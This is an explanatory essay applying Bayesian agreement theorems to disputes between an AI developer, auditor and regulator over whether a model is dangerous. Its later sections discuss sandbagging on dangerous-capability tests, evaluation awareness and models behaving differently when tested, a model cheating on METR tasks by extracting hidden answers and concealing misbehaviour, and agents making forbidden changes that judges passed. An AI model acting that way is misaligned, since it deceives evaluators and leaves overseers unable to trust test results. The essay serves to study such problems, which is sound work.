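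Suppose the true state is 1. The developer gives danger a probability of 1/2. The auditor cannot rule out states 1, 2 and 3, so it gives 1/3. The developer knows the auditor's estimate because the state must be 1 or 2, and the auditor would give 1/3 in either. The auditor knows the developer's estimate because the developer would give 1/2 in every state. But the auditor thinks the state may be 3. In that state, the developer could not rule out state 4, so it would think the auditor might be certain of danger. The auditor's estimate is therefore not common knowledge, and the two can disagree while knowing that they disagree.

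### Reaching agreement by announcing estimates

The disagreement in that example ends if the parties state their estimates aloud. The auditor says 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. The developer still thinks 1/2 and says so. If the state were 3, the developer would have become sure that the model was safe after hearing the auditor's estimate, so the auditor can infer from the developer's answer that the state is not 3. The auditor then moves to 1/2, and they agree.

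Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that parties who keep announcing their estimates to each other always end up agreeing if they have a common prior and there are finitely many states. Each announcement either rules out some states or gives the listener no new information. Because the number of states is finite, the announcements eventually stop being informative. The estimates are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

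The parties exchange only probabilities, not the evidence behind them. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If a developer who shares the regulator's prior announces an unexpectedly low estimate of the risk, the regulator should conclude that the developer has seen reassuring evidence.

But a summary of the evidence can leave out what matters. Suppose a safeguard works only if its version matches the model's. Each has two possible versions, and all four combinations are equally likely. The developer knows only the model's version, and the auditor knows only the safeguard's. Both give danger a probability of 1/2, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. Their agreement is common knowledge, but if they had told each other the versions, they would know whether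 the safeguard works. A regulator that collects experts' estimates instead of their evidence could end up with this kind of consensus.

### When the estimates are only nearly common knowledge

An approximate version of the theorem holds without strict common knowledge, which organisations rarely achieve. Monderer and Samet proved that if parties with a common prior have common *p*-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Zvika Neeman later lowered the limit to 1 − *p*. With common 0.99-belief, the parties' estimates can therefore differ by at most 1 percentage point.

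The reason for the lower limit is fairly simple. For each party there is an event, made up of whole cells of its partition, throughout which its posterior is constant. Given its own event, each party assigns a probability of at least *p* to the overlap between the two events. Let *h* be the probability of danger given the overlap, which is the same for both parties because they have a common prior. Each party's posterior is then a weighted average of *h*, with a weight of at least *p*, and some unknown number between 0 and 1. Both posteriors therefore lie between *ph* and *ph* + (1 − *p*), so they differ by at most 1 − *p*.

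Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove similar limits without assuming, as the earlier work did, that the possible states can be listed one by one. They measure two kinds of imperfection on an event *B*. Each party may be slightly wrong about whether *B* has occurred, with errors that add up to at most a fraction *δ* of *B*'s probability. The parties' posteriors may also differ from the stated ones in a fraction *ε* of *B*. If 3*δ* + 2*ε* is no more than 1, the stated posteriors differ by at most

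(2*δ* + *ε*) / (1 + *δ*)

With both fractions at 1%, the limit is about 3 percentage points.

They also prove that the parties need not know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that each party's estimate lies in a certain range, the two ranges must overlap. This is useful because organisations seldom publish probabilities, but their decisions reveal ranges. Suppose everyone knows that a developer deploys only when it puts the danger below 5%, and that a regulator objects only when it puts the danger above 5%. If the developer openly wants to deploy and the regulator openly objects, the ranges do not overlap, so the two parties cannot have a common prior.

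The guarantee is weaker when parties exchange estimates through a noisy channel. Pawlowitsch and colleagues show that if the variance of the noise is at most *ε*, the average squared difference between the final estimates is at most 2√(*ε*V), where V is the variance of the quantity they are estimating. If the parties share a 10% prior for danger and a typical announcement error is 1 percentage point, the bound allows a typical gap of nearly 8 points.

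### The running example without a common prior

In the running example, the parties have different priors but agree on the pass rates of 95% for a safe model and 30% for a dangerous one. After a public pass, Bayes' rule gives the regulator a posterior of

0.40 × 0.30 / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 17.4%

The same calculation for the others, and for a fail, gives the following probabilities of danger.

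| Party | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2% | 0.6% | 22% |
| Auditor | 10% | 3.4% | 61% |
| Regulator | 40% | 17.4% | 90% |

After a pass, the developer and the auditor have posteriors below the 5% line and would accept deployment, while the regulator has one well above it and would not. If their priors are also public, anyone can reproduce the table, so all three posteriors are common knowledge. The parties have then agreed to disagree, even though none of them has hidden anything or reasoned incorrectly.

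If the parties had a common prior, the same disagreement would require them to be quite unsure of each other's views. By Neeman's limit, a developer at 0.6% and a regulator at 17.4% could not then have common p-belief of their posteriors for any *p* above about 0.83.

After a fail, the developer's and the regulator's probabilities are 68 percentage points apart, much further than before the test, but all three parties' probabilities are above 5%, so they all oppose deployment. Parties can therefore agree on what to do while disagreeing widely about the risk. The regulator would oppose deployment after either result, so this test cannot change its decision. A party would accept deployment after a pass only if its prior was below about 14%.

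Announcing estimates does not help the parties agree here. The regulator could already have worked out the developer's estimate of 0.6% from the developer's prior and the public result. It also knows that the developer has seen only the same pass as everyone else, so it won't take the low figure as a sign that the developer has seen something reassuring.

Disclosure would help if the parties differed in what they had seen. Suppose instead that the developer and the regulator both start from 10%, but the developer has privately run a second, independent test with the same error rates, and the model failed it. After the public pass, the regulator is at 3.4% and would accept deployment, but the developer is at 33%. A rule that made the developer publish its internal tests would bring the regulator into agreement at 33%.

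In the running example, there is no internal test to publish. The regulator's odds of danger were almost 33 times the developer's before the test, and they remain so after either result, because both parties multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. Disclosure rules can remove differences of information, but they cannot remove differences of prior. (If the parties also disagreed about what the test measures, they would use different likelihood ratios, and the gap could even widen.)

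### Finding out whether there is a common prior

*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof of a test for whether parties have a common prior. Morris and Feinberg had each proved the result earlier. A bet is a set of payments between the parties that add up to zero in every state. The parties have no common prior exactly when, for some bet, it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain.

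The developer and the regulator can easily find a bet that both expect to profit from. If the model publicly passes the evaluation, the developer can then charge the regulator 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the model proves dangerous. The regulator thinks the contract is worth 17.4 cents, so it expects to gain 12.4 cents. The developer thinks it is worth 0.6 cents, so it expects to gain 4.4 cents. Since the result and the priors are public, both expectations are common knowledge.

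After a pass, any price between 0.6 and 17.4 cents would attract both sides. A price of 5 cents per dollar matches the 5% risk threshold for deployment, so two parties on opposite sides of that threshold can always bet against each other at this price. After a fail, the developer would refuse to sell at 5 cents because it would think the contract was worth 22 cents. At 50 cents, both would again expect to gain, the developer by 28 cents and the regulator by 40. Samet's condition covers every state, so the complete bet sets the price at 5 cents after a pass and 50 cents after a fail.

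Public authorities do not take bets on disasters, and the parties would need a way to establish that the model had proved dangerous. But for the test, it is enough that such prices exist.

No such bet exists when the parties have a common prior. A party that expects to gain in every state also expects to gain on average under its prior. But the two parties' payments add up to zero, so under the same prior their average gains must also add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

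The proof of the converse is geometric. A party's beliefs at each state fix how it divides probability among the states within each of its cells, but not how much probability its prior gave to each cell. The party could therefore have started from any of a set of priors. Samet observes that this set contains all the weighted averages of the beliefs that the party might end up with. A common prior is a point that lies in every party's set. If two parties' sets do not overlap, a flat boundary separates them, and the numbers that define the boundary are the payments in a bet that both would accept. After the public pass, each party has only one cell, so its set is a single point. The developer's point is at 0.6% and the regulator's is at 17.4%, and a price between the two separates them.

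Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, extends the test to priors that are close but not equal. He defines a distance between the parties' priors and proves that, for any bet, it cannot be common knowledge that every party expects to gain at least that distance times the bet's largest payment. Parties whose priors nearly match can therefore find only bets with small expected gains.

### Why questioning the parties may not reveal the cause

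A mediator may want to know whether a developer and a regulator disagree because they have different priors or because they have different information. The mediator could ask each for its own estimate, then for its guess at the other's estimate, then for what it thinks the other would guess about its own, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of levels is enough to tell, as long as the number of states is finite and neither party gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. Whatever level the mediator stops at, there is a case with a common prior in which both parties would have given the same answers as they did here.

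In Lipman's example, two people disagree about the value of an asset. In a version with an AI model, the regulator's prior probability that the model is dangerous is 2/3 and the developer's is 1/3. Neither has private information, and all of this is common knowledge.

We can imitate this with a common prior by using eight equally likely cases. The model is dangerous in D1 to D4 and safe in S1 to S4. Each party now has private information but still cannot tell certain cases apart.

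| Party | Groups of cases that it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Regulator | D1, D2, S1; D3, D4, S2; S3, S4 |
| Developer | D1, S1, S2; D2, S3, S4; D3, D4 |

Let the true case be D1. Two of the regulator's three possible cases are dangerous, so its estimate is 2/3. One of the developer's three is dangerous, so its estimate is 1/3. The regulator is sure that the developer's estimate is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in all three cases the regulator considers possible (D1, D2 and S1). Likewise, the developer is sure that the regulator's estimate is 2/3. A mediator who stopped here would have heard the same answers as in the version with different priors.

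The two versions differ at the next level. The regulator thinks the case may be D2. In D2, the developer could not rule out S3, where the regulator would be certain that the model was safe. So the regulator is not sure that the developer knows the regulator's estimate. Doubling the number of cases moves this difference one level further away, and repeated doubling can move it beyond any level a mediator might reach.

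The parties give the same answers in both versions, but disclosing their evidence would change their beliefs in only one. If they pooled their information in the eight-case version, only D1 and S1 would remain possible, and both parties would move to 1/2. In the version with different priors, they have nothing to pool, so they stay at 2/3 and 1/3. A mediator could therefore learn more by having both sides disclose their evidence and seeing how much they still disagree than by asking more about their beliefs. This works only if the disclosure is complete, because otherwise the remaining disagreement may come from evidence they withheld.

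Public accounts of actual disputes rarely show whether the parties had different evidence or started from different beliefs. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was. The government may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked, or it may have been more worried from the start. The Center for AI Safety's account fits both explanations.

Lipman shows mathematically that situations with common priors are *dense* among all situations, so every situation has one with a common prior arbitrarily close to it. This does not mean that common priors are common in practice. Lipman counts two situations as close when the parties' beliefs are the same in both up to a high level, and he warns that people may still behave very differently in them. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, instead compares all the beliefs that two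 parties could hold over a fixed set of states. He finds that, for most ways of dividing up the states, beliefs consistent with a common prior are extremely rare.

### May rational parties have different priors?

Economists usually assume a common prior. In 1987, Aumann observed that common priors were "explicit or implicit in the vast majority" of the economic literature on people with different information, and Hellman wrote twenty years later that this was still true. The usual justification is the "Harsanyi doctrine", named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It holds that people with no information would assign the same probabilities, so any later differences must come from what they have learned.

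On this view, the 2% and the 40% in the running example are really posteriors, not priors. The developer's figure reflects months of working with the model, and the regulator's reflects having seen what went wrong at other companies. This experience is unrecorded, but if the two parties could share it in full, they would agree.

Hellman reports the objection that people have never all had the same information, because they have different experiences from birth and interpret them through their own picture of the world. An organisation's outlook is similarly hard to trace. The regulator's officials could not list every case that made them cautious. Even if they could, the developer would have to agree on how much each case should count, and its judgement would depend on its own prior.

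Stephen Morris argued in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that the usual standards of rationality do not require a common prior. They require each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to be updated correctly on new evidence. A developer who puts the risk at 2% and a regulator who puts it at 40% can both meet these standards.

Stock markets are weak evidence against common priors. If traders had a common prior, it could never be common knowledge that both sides expected to gain from a purely speculative trade, yet people trade shares in enormous quantities. But Hellman notes that attitudes to risk, errors of reasoning, the cost of exchanging information or a lack of common knowledge may explain this trading instead.

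Another defence of the assumption is that without it, theorists could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. Hellman disputes this by showing how to calculate a particular pair of priors from two parties' beliefs, one for each party. If the parties' estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the gap between the estimates equals the gap between the values these priors imply for it. When the two priors are the same, the gap is zero, so Aumann's theorem is a special case.

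Faruk Gul questioned in 1998 whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning when the parties were never in the earlier situation that the "prior" describes. The betting test partly answers this objection because it depends only on the parties' current beliefs. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, develop this answer but also concede part of Gul's point. They study a stricter test, which rules out any bet from which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody, in some state, expects to gain. They show that, in models with infinitely many states, beliefs can pass this test even though no probability distribution, or set of distributions, captures the fact that they pass. They therefore prefer the term "consistency of beliefs" and regard the earlier situation as at most a convenient fiction.

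This gives the assumption a meaning but does not show that rational people must satisfy it. A developer and a regulator who would bet against each other have inconsistent beliefs in this sense, but both may still be rational.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), the philosopher Harvey Lederman finds that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, the parties must have common knowledge of what their common prior is and that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule. Weakening either assumption allows people with a common prior to knowingly disagree. A regulator that suspects the developer of reasoning badly might therefore reject its estimate even though both started from the same prior. So an open disagreement does not by itself prove that the parties' priors differ, and the conclusion drawn above from a public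 dispute over deployment holds only if each side trusts the other's reasoning.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson made perhaps the most practical argument for a common prior, based on what people believe about where their priors came from. To keep a prior that differs from someone else's, a person must think that their own prior formed in a way that tracks the truth and the other person's did not. Two people who agree closely enough about the origins of both priors must have the same prior.

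Hanson's argument was not about AI, but it suggests a question that a developer and a regulator could each ask about their own prior. The developer could ask whether, with so much money at stake, it would have arrived at 2% even if its model were dangerous. If so, it has little reason to prefer its own prior to the regulator's. The regulator could ask whether its officials, who might face more blame for a disaster than for a delay, would have arrived at 40% even if the model were safe. Both questions are hard to answer, and each party may see the other's bias more easily than its own.

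## Does more testing bring the parties together?

If a developer and a regulator agree on how often safe and dangerous models pass the tests, enough evidence will make the difference between their priors unimportant. If they are unsure of those rates, they can study the same results forever and still disagree, and some results will push them further apart.

The theorems in question come from statistics, economics and philosophy, and applying them to AI tests is again an adaptation.

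### When the parties agree about the test

In the running example, the regulator still puts the probability of danger at 17.4% after one pass, above the 5% threshold for deployment. Suppose the auditor runs more tests with the same error rates, and their results are independent given whether the model is safe or dangerous. Each further pass multiplies everybody's odds of danger by 0.32. A second pass lowers the regulator's probability to 6.2% and a third lowers it to 2.1%, so after three passes all three parties would accept deployment.

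The regulator's odds of danger are still almost 33 times the developer's, as they were at the start, but this ratio matters less as both odds shrink. After five passes, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.2% and the developer puts it at 0.006%. If the model were dangerous, it would fail about 70% of the tests. Each fail multiplies the odds by 14, so the parties' estimates would converge near 100%.

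David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. If two parties with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, then each can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will converge. This means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event, however complicated, will shrink to zero.

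The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two parties gave to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles to a positive number. It could not settle if the parties' forecasts kept differing substantially, because new data would keep fitting one party's forecasts better than the other's, which would change the ratio.

The condition is strict because it also covers events that involve the whole infinite stream of test results. Suppose the developer is certain that the model has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the regulator is certain that the figure is 60%. Both think that any finite run of passes and fails is possible. But each gives zero probability to the other's figure as the long-run pass rate, so the condition fails. Because each is certain of its own figure, neither will ever change its forecast, whatever the results.

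Convergence can also be slow. QuantEcon simulated a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, watched by a sceptic who starts out expecting 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 1 percentage point, but the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event is still 23 points.

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem is about forecasts of data, but a regulator cares about whether a model is dangerous. This difference doesn't matter in the running example, because only a safe model has a long-run pass rate of 95% and only a dangerous one has a rate of 30%. Real tests seldom have such a clear link between pass rate and safety.

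### What each side expects the test to do to the other

Before a test, each party can expect the other's estimate to move in a particular direction. A party that follows Bayes' rule can't expect this of its own estimate. The regulator, for example, starts at 40% and thinks it will end up at either 17.4% or 90%, which average 40% when weighted by the chances it gives to a pass and a fail.

The developer, with its 2% prior, thinks the model is 93.7% likely to pass. So on average it expects the regulator to end up at

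0.937 × 17.4% + 0.063 × 90.3% ≈ 22%

The regulator thinks a pass is only 69% likely. It knows that the developer would move to 0.64% after a pass and 22.2% after a fail, so on average it expects the developer to end up at

0.69 × 0.64% + 0.31 × 22.2% ≈ 7%

The developer therefore expects the test to bring the regulator down from 40% to about 22%, while the regulator expects it to bring the developer up from 2% to about 7%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that this pattern is general. Each party expects new information to move the other, on average, towards its own prior but not past it, and expects a more informative test to produce more movement. The developer would expect a useless test to leave the regulator at 40% and a perfect test to bring the regulator down to 2% on average, because the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a perfect test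 will reveal danger.

The theorem requires that the parties know each other's priors and agree on the test's error rates. It also requires that the priors and the test results can be put in a suitable order, which is always possible when there are only two states, such as "dangerous" and "safe".

Both parties expect the test to narrow their disagreement on average. The gap is 38 points before the test. The developer expects it to shrink to 20 points, and the regulator expects it to shrink to 33. A fail would widen it to 68, but even the regulator thinks a fail is less likely than a pass. Both can therefore favour running the test, since each expects the result to move the other's belief closer to its own.

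People's expectations only partly match the theorem. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how new evidence would change another person's belief in various factual statements, some of them politically charged. Participants did expect the other person's belief to move towards their own. But they expected hardly any more movement from accurate evidence than from poor evidence, mainly because they underestimated how strongly others respond to accurate evidence. A developer that made the same mistake might see little point in paying for a better test, believing that the regulator would barely respond.

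### When the parties are unsure what a pass means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, studied what happens when people are unsure how the evidence relates to the truth. If each party is certain that a test's results point the right way more often than not, they will all expect to learn the truth and to agree, even if they are unsure or disagree about how accurate the test is. They may not expect this if they cannot rule out that the results usually point the wrong way.

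A simple example, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. Suppose that any model's long-run pass rate is either 70% or 30%. The parties think that a safe model has a 90% chance of having the 70% pass rate, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of having it. After enough tests, everyone can see that this model passes 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is then 0.10 / 0.90, or 1/9. Further tests won't change that ratio, because they only measure the pass rate, which is already known, and a model with that pass rate could still be either safe or dangerous.

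The developer therefore ends up at 0.2% and the regulator at 6.9%, which is above the 5% line. More testing of this kind will not bring the regulator below that line. In the betting test for priors, both would still want to trade the contract at 5 cents after infinitely many results.

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still holds in this case. The developer and the regulator agree that the model will pass 70% of future tests, and disagree only about whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and colleagues call this an "identification problem", because a safe model and a dangerous one can produce the same long-run results. Even before the first test, each party is certain that they will still disagree after the last one.

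The two parties in this example interpret the results in the same way. If their interpretations differ enough, shared results can increase their disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in that case, for some pairs of fairly close priors the gap will grow whatever the results are.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that parties who are almost sure how to read the results may still not come close to agreeing. For any case in which the parties would eventually agree, there is some way of adding a tiny amount of doubt about the test that makes each of them nearly certain of a lasting, substantial disagreement.

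For example, suppose the developer is almost sure that safe models pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones 5%, while the regulator is almost sure that the figures are 80% and 20%. Each allows a small chance that the test is uninformative. If the model's pass rate is 95%, the developer concludes that the model is safe. The regulator expected 80% or 20%, so it concludes that the test is uninformative and returns to its prior of 40%. If the pass rate is 80%, the regulator concludes that the model is safe and the developer dismisses the test. Before the test, each party is almost certain that it will learn whether the model is safe and that the other won't.

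Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how much probability the parties gave to pass rates far from the one they expected, because this determines how they react to surprising results. If this probability falls off as fast as the tails of a normal distribution, small doubts leave only small disagreements. If it falls off more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, the disagreement can remain large. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the parties' beliefs may stay close together for a long time before they separate.

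### Five passes that increase a regulator's suspicion

Sandbagging gives a regulator a specific reason to doubt what a pass means. Suppose the regulator thinks that a dangerous model would sandbag with probability 0.9, and that a sandbagging model passes every test. Dangerous models that don't sandbag pass each test 30% of the time, and safe models pass each one 95% of the time, as before. For the regulator, the likelihood ratio of a single pass is

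(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.95 = 0.93 / 0.95 ≈ 0.98

This lowers its estimate only from 40% to 39.5%. For five passes in a row, the ratio is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3⁵) / 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.900 / 0.774 ≈ 1.16

This *raises* its estimate to about 44%. The developer ignores sandbagging and treats the five tests as independent, so it falls below 0.01%.

| Passes in a row | Developer | Regulator, if it trusts the test | Regulator, if it suspects sandbagging |
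|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 17.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 2.1% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 50.1% |

The first few passes rule out most of the dangerous models that don't sandbag, but the regulator thought there were few of those. The remaining dangerous models pass every time, whereas a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each test by accident. Further passes therefore start to count as evidence that the model is dangerous. In a similar example from Acemoglu and colleagues, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site suggests that the measurements are faulty.

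Neither party has made a reasoning error. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that shared evidence lowers the lower estimate and raises the higher one exactly when the parties' likelihood ratios are on opposite sides of 1. Here the five passes together have a ratio of about 0.003 for the developer and 1.16 for the regulator. After one pass, both ratios are below 1, so both estimates fall, but the gap widens slightly because the developer's estimate falls further.

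The rise in the regulator's probability depends on two assumptions. The first is that safe models fail at random, independently on each test. If instead 95% of safe models passed every time and the rest did not, five passes would leave the regulator's probability at 38.7%, and more passes would not lower it. The second is that the regulator very strongly suspects sandbagging. If that suspicion were below about 77%, five passes would reassure the regulator at least a little.

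A much weaker suspicion would still block agreement. If the regulator thought that only 10% of dangerous models sandbag, its estimate would fall to about 8% after four passes and then slowly rise, so it would never accept deployment based on passes alone. If the developer shared this 10% suspicion, its estimate after five passes would be about 0.3%, which is more than forty times its estimate in the table but still low enough for it to deploy.

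A fail would not settle much either. The regulator that strongly suspects sandbagging thinks a fail is only 1.4 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so a fail would raise its estimate to 48%, compared with 90% for a regulator that trusts the test. More tests of the same kind are nearly useless to the suspicious regulator, which needs evidence about whether the model sandbags.

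### Do models recognise tests?

The figure of 0.9 is invented, but developers take the possibility seriously. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

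How often models seem to recognise tests depends on how it is measured. The UK's AISI asked two of Anthropic's models, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). But the rate at which they raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than Opus 4.5.

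In 43% of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how to adjust the likelihood ratio.

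Studies that did measure the effect differ on its direction. OpenAI's researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test.

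How the models interpreted the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they had only roughly matched the test cases to real ones.

Other results point the opposite way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in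 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed signs of awareness and 39% of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes overall.

A developer could cite OpenAI's finding to discount a fail, since a safe model may fail because it misunderstands the test, and a regulator could cite the Fable result to discount a pass. Both would be using real evidence, but each would probably be more convinced by the evidence that fits its prior. None of these studies shows models hiding a dangerous capability, which is what the sandbagging calculation assumes. They concern whether models behave well, and it is easier to explain why a model would behave better during a test than why it would do worse on purpose.

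Evaluators can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily it can recognise a particular test. An auditor could use it to show a sceptical regulator that a given test is hard to spot, although the tool cannot show what a model would do if it spotted the test anyway.

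One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model, meaning a judgement of whether the model's aims and behaviour are what its developer intends. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which also mentions the case, calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

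### When the result depends on how one scores it

The parties may also disagree about how to turn a model's behaviour into a score. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to a task. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

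| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment has some merit. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, so counting the attempt as a success would exaggerate its skill at software work. But the model may have been able to do the task without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate that skill. Leaving such attempts out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

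A developer that wanted a low figure and a regulator that feared a high one could each find a defensible number in the same data. Fixing the scoring rule in advance would have given them a single number, though they might still have disagreed about what it meant. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Even a very consistent scoring method may not measure what the parties care about. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and scored each conversation in several ways. One method compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Another had a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent had passed. When the language model scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it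 agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations.

In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The judge passed the conversation because it was polite and ended smoothly, but the database check failed it. Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which an agent made a forbidden change like this. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly.

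These were not safety tests, and the figures could be quite different for tests of hacking or biology. But they illustrate why repeating a test can mislead. If a developer ran the judge five times on the same conversation and got five passes, it would learn little more than from one, because the judge would make the same mistake each time. The developer in the sandbagging example reached 0.006% by treating five passes as five independent pieces of evidence.

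### What evaluators conclude from such results

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator that distrusted those scores, or expected a sudden departure from the trend, could accept everything METR reported about the time-horizon test and still reject its conclusion.

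METR reasoned about the model's misbehaviour much as the suspicious regulator does. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A developer could easily present the same decline as evidence of progress.

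METR said that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell these two explanations apart, which a traditional evaluation before release does not provide. METR also warned the public not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the purposes of METR's model evaluations as understanding what models can do and trying out arrangements for outside evaluators.

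## Can a result be believed when whoever reports it has a stake?

A developer usually wants its model to look safe, and an auditor hired by the developer may want to keep the client. Outsiders can still learn a lot from what the developer publishes if it can't fake results and they know which results it has. If they don't know whether it ran a test, it can hide a bad result by saying nothing. An outside auditor helps most when it doesn't depend on the developer for work and somebody checks its reports.

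The theory comes from the economics of selling and of company accounts, and the examples with AI developers are again adaptations.

### Why a developer might publish a bad result

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed around 1981 that a seller who can't lie may end up revealing everything. Suppose a test gives a model a safety score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and all four scores are equally likely. The developer can publish the score or withhold it, but can't publish a false one. Everyone knows the developer has a score, and the developer wants the regulator to expect as high a score as possible.

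1. If developers kept quiet whatever their score, the regulator would expect the average, 2.5. A developer with a 4 would therefore publish.
2. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A developer with a 3 would therefore publish.
3. Silence would then mean a 1 or 2, which average 1.5. A developer with a 2 would therefore publish.
4. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator treats silence as a 1.

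Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a shorter proof, about a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The salesman could always report everything, so he never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so if he never underrates a product, he can't overrate one either.

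Unravelling can work without a common prior. Milgrom calls one piece of news more favourable than another only if it leads to a better opinion whatever the listener's prior. In the running example, a pass is more favourable than a fail, because safe models pass more often than dangerous ones. If everyone knew that the developer had a result, they would all read its silence as a fail. The auditor would move to 61% and the regulator to 90%, just as if the developer had published a fail.

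The parties do have to agree on which results are good. The regulator that strongly suspected sandbagging became more worried as the passes added up, so a developer facing that regulator might prefer to publish one pass instead of ten.

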